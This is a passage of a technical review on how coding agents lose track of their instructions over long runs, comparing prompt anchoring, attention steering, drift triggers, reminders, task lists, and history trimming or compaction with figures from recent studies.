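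A script can provide a trigger for some rules, for example by checking whether a proposed edit touches a forbidden directory. Another model can look for less obvious problems. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses a second model as a critic that warns a coding agent when it sticks to an early hypothesis or repeats failed commands. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 8.8%, and the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28. Some of that gain probably came from the stronger model understanding the bugs better. Such a critic could also switch on SPA, but if it can already tell the agent what is wrong, anchoring may add little.

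### A second copy of the model's memory

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. SPA's masked run can't reuse most of them. From the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on the text it attended to, including the prompt. Masking the prompt therefore changes the stored state of every later token, even in file listings and test results that came from outside the model. The masked and unmasked runs can share only the state of tokens before the anchored text.

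CodeLlama 7B needs 0.5 MB per token, so a 100,000-token trajectory would require a second store of about 50 GB. Many newer models need less memory because their attention heads share keys and values. Qwen3-32B needs about 0.25 MB per token, or 25 GB for the same trajectory.

The memory needed for anchoring depends heavily on where the anchored text is. If it is a correction 90,000 tokens into the trajectory, the runs can share everything before it, and the second store for Qwen3-32B takes only about 2.5 GB. Recent text therefore takes much less memory to anchor, but dilution should also have affected it least.

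Using SPA only when needed saves less compute than it might seem. If a trigger fires at step 60, the masked run has no stored state, so the model first has to reprocess the trajectory from the anchored text onwards. The same happens whenever the anchored text changes. Models process existing text much faster than they write new text, but reprocessing the trajectory every few steps would still take a lot of compute.

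Attention steering needs no masked run, but it affects the stored state of new tokens, which the model computes while steering is on. If the user withdraws a rule and the software stops steering towards it, the text written during steering still reflects the rule.

The choice of steering method also matters more in long contexts. If attention is spread evenly, a 10-token rule in a 100,000-token trajectory gets 0.01% of it. PASTA's usual setting and split-softmax with k = 0.5 would each raise that share to about 1%, while Spotlight with a 10% target would raise it to about 9%. When the initial share is 1%, PASTA is by far the strongest of the three, so settings that work for a short program may be far too weak or too strong for an agent.

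### Whether the contrast weakens

SPA may also lose its effect as the agent writes more about its task. This is an inference from how the method works, as no published experiment appears to have measured SPA's contrast over an agent's run.

At the start of a run, only the prompt states the goal. Forty turns later, the agent may have restated it in a plan, code comments and the code. Masking the prompt leaves these copies in place, so the full and masked runs should produce more similar logits, leaving SPA a smaller difference to amplify.

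The consequences depend on whether the copies are correct. In the table, the "lead" is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's logit at the point where the agent writes the string of vowels. The numbers are again invented.

| What the agent has written | Lead with full prompt | Lead with prompt masked | Contrast | ω needed for the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the goal | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | Above 1.125 |
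| "Count the uppercase vowels" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | No change needed |
| "Count the vowels" | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | Above 10 |

An accurate plan weakens the contrast but also makes anchoring unnecessary. A plan that leaves out "uppercase" weakens the contrast just when the agent needs help, and no usable value of ω would correct the mistake. Masking the accurate copies together with the prompt would restore some of the contrast, but masking the faulty plan as well would make SPA amplify the plan's error. The software would therefore have to identify which copies were faulty, and if it could do that, it could correct them instead.

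Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, provide some indirect evidence. They took statements from agents' answers, such as a promise that travel insurance would pay a full refund, and tried to trace each one to the earlier turns it depended on. One method, similar to SPA's masked run, hides sentences from a model and measures how much less likely the statement becomes. In simulated customer-service conversations, searching the whole conversation once with this method found 22% to 28% of the original sources, depending on the model. Tracing back one step at a time, from each answer to the text it relied on, found 76% to 80%. Later turns apparently incorporate information from earlier ones, and the model then relies on the later version.

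They also separated the effect of the number of steps from the effect of distance, using a single search based on attention weights. In one of their two datasets, the search found 65% of the sources that a statement depended on directly and that were at most four turns away. At the same distance, it found only 30% of sources that were two or three steps removed. It found 32% of direct sources at least ten turns away. Restating information thus seems to make its source about as hard to find as distance does.

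This is far from a test of SPA. Small open models did the tracing, mostly in conversations that GPT-4.1 had generated. The scoring ignored any turn that scored less than 85% of the top one, so a source could have considerable influence and still count as missed. Most of the statements contained facts like dates and amounts, which an agent can copy once and reuse, but the model may refer back to the prompt more often for a rule such as "use no imports".

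Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found that a code model goes back to the prompt for work it has not started. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B prompts that listed two to four small operations to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes, with the first ones already written. They then replaced the stored keys and values that 250 attention heads read from the task description with those from a prompt with a different next operation. The model wrote the substituted operation about 94% of the time, even when the other prompt asked for a different programming language. A further comparison showed that the task description influenced the model's choice more than the code written so far did.

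SPA's contrast should therefore stay large for requirements that appear only in the prompt. In these experiments, the finished code did not include the next operation, so the model had no other copy to use. An agent that starts by writing a detailed plan has a second copy of any requirement the plan restates. If both findings carry over to agents, the contrast should weaken mainly when the agent restates a requirement, and the amount of text since the prompt should matter less.

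### Models behind an API

Companies that host closed models usually don't provide the full logits that SPA needs or the internal access that attention steering needs. Some return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but to use these for SPA, a developer would still have to make two requests per token and could miss a token that the contrast would have promoted.

Tang and colleagues get around the problem by having an open model read a closed model's transcript. This can help explain a past answer but can't change how the closed model writes the next one.

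### Guidance, repetition and split-softmax in conversation

Li and colleagues ran the most relevant multi-turn comparison, testing classifier-free guidance, system prompt repetition, and split-softmax on Llama 2 70B chat. In each conversation, two copies of the model with different system prompts talked for 16 turns (eight rounds), one as the chatbot under test and the other as the user. Li and colleagues chose one system prompt from each of five categories: the language of the reply, its format, a character to play, facts to remember, and multiple-choice answers. They used all twenty ordered pairs of these prompts.

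In each round, they replaced the simulated user's message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program. For example, a chatbot told to answer in French might be asked what a tourist should do in London, and the score was the estimated probability that the reply was in French. In an earlier experiment with 200 pairs of prompts, the unmodified chatbot had gradually stopped following its own system prompt and started following the simulated user's.

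Guidance and split-softmax each have a strength setting. For repetition, the researchers varied the probability of inserting the system prompt before a user message. They compared the methods at settings that lowered the chatbot's accuracy by similar amounts on MMLU questions asked in the fourth turn. Averaged over the conversation, split-softmax did about as well as repetition when the allowed drop in accuracy was small, and better than both other methods when it was larger.

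The round-by-round results, which compare all three methods at an MMLU loss of about 0.5, matter more for agents. Guidance kept the chatbot very close to its system prompt in the first round, but the benefit did not last. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation, and repetition worked best in the later rounds.

Guidance may have faded because the runs with and without the system prompt became more alike. The run without the prompt still includes the chatbot's earlier replies, so if those are in French, it will tend to continue in French. If the chatbot has already slipped into English, both runs will tend towards English. Repetition avoids this problem by adding a new copy of the instruction near the end of the context. But Li and colleagues did not report the difference between the two runs over time, so the decline may have another cause, such as guidance producing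 slightly odd replies that affected later ones.

SPA has the same form as guidance, so the result is a good reason to doubt that SPA with a fixed strength would keep working over a long conversation. It is weaker evidence of how much SPA would help a coding agent. The experiment used Llama 2, a 2023 model with a context of only 4,096 tokens, and involved no tools or code. Most of the instructions applied to every reply, whereas a rule about database migrations might matter only once in a run. MMLU accuracy is also a poor measure of how much performance a coding agent could lose.

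Prompt anchoring may help newer models less. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 lost little performance when Tack and colleagues revealed coding tasks over several turns. Anchoring could recover only a few percentage points there, while any harm it caused would apply to all the tasks the agent already solved.

### Steering agents that use tools

No published study appears to have tested SPA, classifier-free guidance or attention steering on a coding-agent benchmark. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested Spotlight over five turns of conversation, but not with an agent that uses tools.

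The closest test of steering in tool-using agents is by Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*. Most of the methods they tested use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state to encourage a certain behaviour. In 600 multi-turn conversations, the agent had to call a tool when it could, ask for missing information, or decline when it had no suitable tool. The figures are the percentages of conversations it handled correctly throughout:

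| Model | No steering | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, steering beat a written instruction by six conversations, and the table shows only the best of several steering methods for each model. One of these is the most similar to attention steering because it shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. It scored 8.2%, 3.3% and 0.7%, about the same as no steering.

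In a separate test with only one follow-up, a good first decision did not guarantee a good second one. One steering method led Qwen3-8B to the right first decision 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for a written instruction. But the model then made the correct tool call only 16.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% with the written instruction. Constant steering may be part of the problem, because an agent steered towards asking for missing information has to stop asking once the user provides it. Anchoring a fixed piece of text could cause similar problems, although none of these methods amplifies text from the prompt.

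*AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to assign rewards while training an agent with reinforcement learning. It traces attention backwards from the final response to estimate which earlier steps mattered, then sets each step's reward accordingly. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, rose from 91.2% with standard training to 97.1%. Attention evidently contains useful information about which steps matter. But the method doesn't raise the trained agent's attention to its prompt during a run, so the result doesn't show that steering attention would help.

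### Intervening only on signs of drift

*Geometry of Divergence*, by Liang and colleagues, tests a way to decide when an agent needs help. After each user message, the method records a hidden state, the vector that represents the current token at one of the model's middle layers. If hₜ is this vector at turn t, the change since the previous turn is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The method then compares the directions of the last two changes:

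κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (|vₜ| |vₜ₋₁|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and a value near −1 means it has turned back. A second signal, the variance slope, measures whether the states spread out or draw together as the run continues.

Liang and colleagues compared successful and failed runs in six combinations of task and model. Failed runs had a lower average κ in all six. The difference was 0.15 in short coding conversations and between 0.03 and 0.09 elsewhere. Failed runs also had lower variance slopes, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model on airline tasks.

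They then used the signals to control two Qwen3 models on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. When a signal crossed its threshold, the agent switched on its thinking mode for that turn and reasoned before acting. The intervention did not emphasize the prompt in any way. These are averages over the two models and two kinds of task:

| When the agent thinks | Success rate | Tokens per task |
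| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Every turn | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns, then when variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |
| First two turns, then when κ is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% | 96,400 |

The paper's main result is an increase from 24.1% to 39.6%, using whichever of the two signals did better in each of the four settings. Most of the increase comes from having the model think at all. Adding the κ trigger gains 4.5 points over thinking only in the first two turns, and uses fewer tokens.

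That smaller gain depends on the threshold. For Qwen3-14B on retail tasks, the success rate was 39.7% with a threshold of −0.20. With −0.25 it was 36.3%, almost the same as the 36.1% with no trigger after the second turn. The best threshold differed between settings, and Liang and colleagues seem to have chosen it on the same tasks they report results for.

The triggers also may not work by detecting drift. Successful runs had higher variance slopes, so a high slope should mean the run is going well, yet the second trigger fires when the slope is high and still improved the results. Thinking at some later turns may help regardless of which turns they are. In the same retail setting, thinking whenever the agent was about to look something up gave 39.3%, nearly as good as κ, though the best action to trigger on was different for airline tasks. A control that switched on thinking equally often,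 but at random turns, would show how much the signals contribute.

The same signals could be used to switch on SPA, so that it leaves most of the agent's correct actions alone. Nobody appears to have tried this. One danger is that the agent may be right to change direction, as when a coding agent abandons a wrong theory about a bug. Anchoring the old plan then would push the agent back towards the mistake.

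### A test for coding agents

A direct test would need an open coding model from 2026 and projects with rules that scripts can check, like those in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Some rules should change partway through each project. The test could work as follows:

1. Run the unmodified agent and save its files and trajectory before every action.
2. Find the first action that breaks a rule and return to the snapshot just before it. Also pick snapshots where the agent went on to follow every rule, to measure the harm that anchoring does.
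3. Continue from each snapshot several times under each of the conditions in the table.
4. Check the rules after the next relevant action, and run the project's tests at the end.

| Condition | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified agent with a new random sample | Shows how often a plain retry succeeds |
| SPA on the rules in force | Measures the benefit of anchoring |
| SPA on the original rules, including replaced ones | Measures the harm from outdated instructions |
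| SPA on an unrelated passage of the same length | Serves as a placebo |
| Spotlight on the rules in force | Tests attention steering |
| Rules in force repeated at the end of the context | Tests a plain reminder |

Starting from the same snapshot gives every condition the same history, so differences between runs can't come from chance events before the snapshot. The researchers should choose ω and Spotlight's target on separate projects. They should also count the computation used to process the trajectory for the masked run, and give the plain retry a similar amount.

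The experiment could also test whether the agent's own restatements of a rule weaken the contrast. At the token where the agent breaks the rule, the researchers would measure the difference between the full and masked logits, then remove the restatements and measure it again. If the difference grows, the restatements were weakening the contrast, but if it stays small, the prompt had lost its influence for some other reason.

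Small gains would take many runs to detect. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 50% one requires about 1,600 independent runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Continuations from the same snapshot tend to resemble each other, so many snapshots with a few continuations each are better than a few snapshots with many.

The reminder is the hardest baseline for SPA to beat. Suppose an agent follows the rule it had broken 40% of the time after a plain retry, 55% with SPA and 70% with a reminder. SPA would have a real effect, but developers would have no reason to use it, because the reminder works better, needs no second run and also works with closed models.

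## Restating the goal and trimming the history in agent runs

Developers without access to a model's internals can strengthen an instruction by repeating it near the end of the context or by removing text that competes with it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents already summarize their history when it gets too long.

If models spread their attention evenly across tokens, trimming the history would be much more effective than restating the goal. Cutting a 100,000-token trajectory to 20,000 tokens would raise a 2,000-token task's share of attention from 2% to 10%, while a 150-token reminder added to the full trajectory would get only 0.15%. A reminder therefore has to benefit from the extra weight that many attention heads give to recent text, or work in some way other than increasing the goal's share of attention.

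### What to restate

The text to repeat could be the whole system prompt, one rule, an unfinished item of work, or a fact the agent found earlier. Suppose an agent runs for 100 turns and its software repeats some text every five turns, which makes 20 copies:

| Repeated text | Tokens added to the context | Tokens processed if the copies stay | Tokens processed if each copy lasts one turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
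| 150-token reminder | 3,000 | 145,500 | 3,000 |
| 4,000-token system prompt | 80,000 | 3,880,000 | 80,000 |

The third column is much larger because the model processes each copy again at every later turn. Storing the processed text reduces this computation, but 80,000 tokens of repeated instructions would still take up much of the context, and most would be irrelevant to the next action.

Selecting a few relevant items can also work better than including everything. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) collected guidelines from an agent's past runs and gave them to it on new tasks. The model, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% of the tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of them, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29. The guidelines were lessons about how to do the work, so the result is only indirect evidence about restating a goal.

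### Task lists

An agent with a task list writes down the steps of its task and ticks them off, so the software can remind it of only the unfinished ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this feature in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. If the agent tries to finish with items still open, the software adds a message listing them. Only the main agent can edit the list, because in early versions its helper agents sometimes tried to update it at the same time.

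Bui does not report a test with the list switched off. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) comes closer to one, with agents doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Giving the agent a plan divided into stages raised its success rate to 92% and cut the average run from 21.6 steps to 16.4. Showing it whole successful runs from similar tasks worked worse than giving it no memory. But the stages came from past successes, so the plan gave the agent new information as well as reminding it of its goal.

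If the first draft of a task list leaves out a requirement such as "uppercase", the agent can tick off every item and still get the program wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by copying the user's requirements into the list word for word.

### When to remind

OpenDev sends a reminder when it detects one of eight conditions:

- a tool failed and the agent did not try again;
- the agent has read files five or more times in a row;
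- it retries an action that the user refused;
- it tries to finish with items left on its list;
- it keeps working after completing the list;
- the user approved a plan but the agent has not started on it;
- a helper agent's results are waiting;
- the agent's closing message is empty.

Bui describes an agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first few turns but has quietly stopped after 20 tool calls. Bui attributes this to attention shifting away from the system prompt, and writes that such failures appeared consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. The eight conditions would catch this failure only if running the tests was also on the task list, because they detect signs that an agent is stuck or stopping too early. A rule such as "use no imports" would need its own check.

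The timing of reminders matters because they can distract the agent. Before OpenDev limited its reminders, some fired on every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them. OpenDev now sends at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about the same series of errors. Specifically telling the agent to read the file again also worked better than telling it to fix the problem. Bui's account of the reminder system describes these improvements without giving success rates.

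*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a system in which a second model follows the agent's work and keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. At fixed intervals, the second model checks whether one of these notes is likely to affect the next action. If so, it adds a short reminder to the agent's next call only.

| Agent | Benchmark | Without reminders | With reminders |
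| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 55.0% | 61.8% |

Choosing when to intervene worked better than sending a reminder every time. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the agent, wrote the reminders, so some of the gain may come from its better understanding of the task. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, the gains shrank to 2.4 and 2.5 points. Many of the reminders also contained facts or warnings about failed attempts, and Wu and colleagues did not separate these from reminders that only restated the goal.

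### Training a supervisor

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a supervisor model to decide when an agent needs help. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answers questions by searching Wikipedia. It often drifts and keeps searching for a topic after it has found what it needs. The supervisor, based on Qwen3-8B, first judges whether the agent's next action is critical by comparing its own probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", which takes about 0.3 seconds. If the action is critical enough, the supervisor reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note that the agent sees for one action.

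During training, the supervisor writes four notes at the same point in a run. The agent continues twice with each note and twice without any, and the supervisor learns to prefer notes that lead to better answers. It also learns to recognize the points where notes change the outcome most.

Shen and colleagues compared these notes with a plan written before the run and a check of the finished answer. The same supervisor model did all three jobs. Without any help, the agent's average score on seven sets of questions was 42.7, where 100 means every answer matched the reference exactly.

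| Type of help | Gain without training | Gain with training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan before the run | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Check after the answer | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| Notes during the run | 1.84 | 6.66 |

The trained supervisor intervened about once per question. When it intervened as often as possible, its gain rose to 17.11 points. The supervisor was instructed to name the exact search query to run or the correction to make, so at that frequency a stronger model was directing much of the search. The notes are therefore unlikely to have worked mainly by reminding the agent of its goal.

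Badly chosen notes can do harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff between agents lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns. The trained version raised the score by 5.34 points.

### Whether longer runs need more reminders

A fixed schedule would have to become more frequent only if drift kept growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. They had three open models from 2024 play customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations from τ-Bench. At each turn they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next tokens were from GPT-4.1's:

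Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here qₜ is the tested model's distribution, pₜ is GPT-4.1's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a second set of conversations, the customer's goal was restated at turns 4 and 7. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the goal.

| Model | Average D, no reminders | Average D, reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
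| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The reminders reduced the divergence by 6% to 12%. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so their effect on later turns may have been larger. But divergence from GPT-4.1 is a poor measure of drift, because a small model that pursues the same goal in different words will show a steady gap even if it never drifts. The judge's scores are better evidence that the reminders helped.

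Dongre and colleagues also argue that some force pulls a drifting model back towards a stable level. To test this, they fitted a line to the change between turns, apparently using data from a second task in which models rewrote a passage under fixed constraints:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force and −a/b as the stable level. However, random noise also produces a negative b. If each turn's divergence varies independently around an average μ, the expected change from the current value is μ − Dₜ, which gives a = μ and b = −1. The fitted b for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, close to the −1 that noise would produce.

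The estimated level for that model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, while the 8B model's fell from 20.4 to 17.6. The 8B model's b with reminders was −2.44. According to the fitted formula, any deviation would grow by 44% and change sign each turn, so the estimated level would not be stable. These runs lasted only eight turns, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent needs more frequent reminders at turn 100 than at turn 10.

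### Which message role to use

Each message in a model's context has a role, such as system, user or tool. OpenDev adds its reminders as user messages at the end of the context, just before the next model call. In early experiments, Bui found that agents followed these noticeably more often than reminders sent as system messages. Bui attributes this to the model treating a new user message as something that needs a response, while another system message doesn't stand out.

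Bui gives no compliance rates for the two roles, and elsewhere describes OpenDev's advice on failed tool calls as a system message. The finding is therefore a reason to test both roles with the model in use, and results may differ between models. A user-role reminder probably also looks like a request from the user, so an incorrect one could do more damage.

Putting the reminder at the end takes less computation than editing the system prompt, because the software can reuse the processed text before the reminder instead of making the model process the whole trajectory again. Editing the system prompt can also fail to change the model's behavior. Menon and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B kept pursuing its old goal after such an edit.

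### What to delete

Trimming can remove different parts of the history:

| Text removed | Text kept | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old tool results | The tool calls and a short placeholder | The agent needs the evidence again |
| The agent's old replies | The user's messages | The agent forgets its decisions |
| Whole old rounds | The instructions and the latest rounds | The agent repeats work or loses track |
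| The entire history | A summary | The summary omits a rule or contains a false claim |

Tool results are the obvious place to start trimming, since Bui estimates that they take up 70% to 80% of the context in a typical OpenDev session. OpenDev saves large results to files and leaves only a short preview in the context. When the context is 80% full, it replaces older results with pointers of about 15 tokens each. It trims further at 85% and 90%, and summarizes the history only at 99%. This reduced the peak space taken by tool results by about 54%, though that doesn't show whether the agent completed more tasks.

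Replacing old results with placeholders can be as effective as summarizing them. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent solved about as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with placeholders as with summaries, at a lower cost. Both methods kept the original task, including its rules, in the context.

### Clearing whole rounds

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* compares four ways of managing the history across eight simulated environments, including mazes, online shopping and household tasks. A round is one observation and the agent's response. One method, periodic clearing, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest one. Another, the moving window, keeps the last six rounds at every step.

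| Model | Full history | Moving window | Periodic clearing | Summary plus latest rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference-trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference-trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, clearing worked as well as summarizing, which suggests that most of the benefit of a summary came from removing the old text. Clearing also avoids the extra model call that a summary needs. It lets the model reuse its stored state until the next deletion, while a moving window changes the start of the history every turn. Clearing therefore made processing the context two to seven times as fast as with the window.

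The preference training, which favours actions based on a shorter history, used 1,000 pairs of actions from each environment and changed only 0.4% of the model's parameters. It added 3.6 points to Qwen3-8B's score with periodic clearing, but only 0.6 to Llama's. Since the training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, these gains may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

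Some tasks need the deleted evidence. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on the household tasks with its full history and 54.5 with clearing, and it also did better on the shopping tasks without clearing. An agent searching a house for an object has to remember which cupboards it has already opened. A coding agent can similarly lose a test result or its reason for rejecting an approach, though it may be able to run the test again.

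The best number of rounds to keep also varies. Across the eight environments, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 68.9 to 62.1 when each deletion left six rounds instead of one. In a web-research test with another model, leaving six rounds gave the best result, 29.3%, compared with 25.0% for leaving none.

### Keeping instructions separate from the conversation

A system that keeps only relevant history can easily delete a standing instruction. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to start every reply with the letter "o". The instruction still applies when the user asks about sports, but a search for related messages would miss it because it has little in common with that question.

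Their method stores lasting instructions separately. A small model classifies each user message, and the software puts any classified as a lasting instruction at the start of the context for all later replies. The software then scores each earlier exchange for similarity to the current message. It includes exchanges that score above 0.7 in full, compresses the chatbot's reply into eight vectors for those between 0.5 and 0.7, and leaves out the rest.

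The results below come from a test of whether Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, kept following an earlier instruction:

| Text supplied to the model | Adherence score |
| --- | --- |
| Full history | 5.76 |
| History with the chatbot's replies compressed | 7.37 |
| Selected history, no separate instructions | 1.95 |
| Selected history and separate instructions | 8.18 |

Until the instructions had their own place in the context, selecting history by topic therefore worked far worse than keeping all of it. That place was at the start of the context, so the gain did not depend on moving the instructions closer to the end.

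Hong and colleagues also tried keeping the separate instructions while either keeping or deleting all the chatbot's replies. Adherence was 6.63 with the replies and 7.89 without them. The replies seem to have made the instruction harder to follow, although deleting them also shortened the context.

The classifier found 89% of lasting instructions, but 38% of the messages it flagged were something else. Flagging an extra message does less harm than missing an instruction. Adding an unnecessary message lowered adherence only to about 7.7, while leaving out the real instructions lowered it to about 2. However, the method as described only adds instructions to its store. If the user withdraws a rule, it stays in the store, and the model has to work out whether it still applies.

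These were chat tests with small models and no tools. The method did not help in two-turn conversations (the quality score was 8.49 out of 10, against 8.54 with the full history), but in conversations of more than 60 turns it raised the score from 6.32 to 7.36.

### Summaries that drop rules

When a coding agent's context is nearly full, the software usually asks the model to summarize its work and then continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. The model can easily leave out a rule that has not mattered yet, even if it will matter ten turns later.

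*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild an existing program. The first user message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

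In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The agent can partly recover a missing feature request by looking at the unfinished code. But a request such as "don't change the login module" leaves no trace in the files, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it. Even then, the agent won't necessarily break the rule, since it may never have a reason to touch the login module.

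Ordinary benchmark scores don't show the loss. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at the lower setting and at most about twice at the higher one. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did do worse with early compaction on one benchmark, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more.

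Saving the complete history to a file did not improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell further, from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has little reason to search for a rule if nothing indicates that the rule is missing. Some software notifies the agent that it is working from a summary, but the notice doesn't identify what the summary left out.

Copying the instructions is more reliable than asking a model to summarize them. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI puts the initial context back above the last user message when it compacts the history in the middle of a task. A rule the user added at turn 30 would also need to be copied. Codex still shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can reduce accuracy.

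Errors accumulate when a summary is made from an earlier summary. OpenDev therefore rebuilds the summary for its reasoning step from the full history every five messages. Bui found that early versions that relied only on summaries lost file and variable names, while versions that kept only recent messages lost the user's goal after ten turns. OpenDev now combines a summary with the full text of the latest exchanges.

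Summaries can also add false certainty. In the web-research test in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, agents that continued from a summary alone answered before the step limit in 64% of cases, compared with 29% when the software deleted the history without summarizing it. But only 37% of the early answers based on a summary were correct, compared with 56% of those given after deletion alone. Keeping six recent rounds alongside the summary removed the problem. In a sample of 15 failed runs, two thirds of the summaries presented something uncertain as definite.

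### Reminders that are ignored or out of date

An agent can ignore a reminder. OpenDev handles one such case by checking for repeated tool calls. If the agent makes the same call three times within its last 20 calls, the software adds a warning and skips the call. If the agent tries again, the software stops and asks the user whether to allow the call. Developers can block any other violation that a script can detect, so the rule holds even if the model ignores it.

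*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* offers some support for this. Rules written into the prompt sharply reduced invalid actions but also led to the lowest success rate of the variants tested. Checking actions with a separate program worked better, but adding the written rules to that program lowered success again. One prompt apparently could not both keep the agent within the rules and help it make progress.

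The agent may also follow outdated reminders. If the user decides that `count_upper` should return 0 instead of raising a `TypeError`, a fixed reminder would keep repeating the old requirement, which would carry extra weight as the latest message. The software should build each reminder from a current list of rules and remove the old version when the user changes one. In Wu and colleagues' system, the second model can delete outdated notes, but it has to identify them first.

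### Why success does not identify the cause

A reminder may work by restoring attention that the goal had lost to the growing context. But it also interrupts the sequence of the agent's own replies, which could weaken the agent's tendency to imitate them. Many of the successful reminders also supplied new information. Repetition helped in the chatbot experiments by Li and colleagues and, less completely, in those by Laban and colleagues. Both results have the same ambiguity.

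Trimming is also hard to interpret, because it removes length and old answers together. Comparing periodic clearing with the moving window does not separate their effects, even though both gave Qwen3-8B an average of six rounds and clearing scored 4 points higher. Dilution also predicts an advantage for clearing, because equal average lengths do not mean equal attention shares. If the prompt is as long as one round and attention is even, the prompt gets a constant 14% with the window. With clearing, it gets 50% just after a deletion and 8% just before the next one, with an average of 19%.

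A maze experiment in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* provides better evidence of imitation. The agent always started from the same position with a history of four moves, which were either sensible or back and forth. It did much worse after the back-and-forth moves, even though the two histories were equally long. With the moving window, these moves soon dropped out of the context, but by then the agent had added similar ones, and it scored only 3.1. Periodic clearing stopped this repetition and raised the score to 32.8. The paper's attention measurements still fit both explanations, because clearing shifted some attention from the agent's old replies to the system prompt.

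The two explanations lead to different advice about what to delete first. If length is the main problem, removing old tool results should help most because they take up most of the context. If imitation is the main problem, removing the agent's own replies should help more, even though they are much shorter. To test this on a coding agent, researchers could delete tool results in some runs and the same number of tokens of replies in others, then compare how often the agent breaks its rules afterwards.
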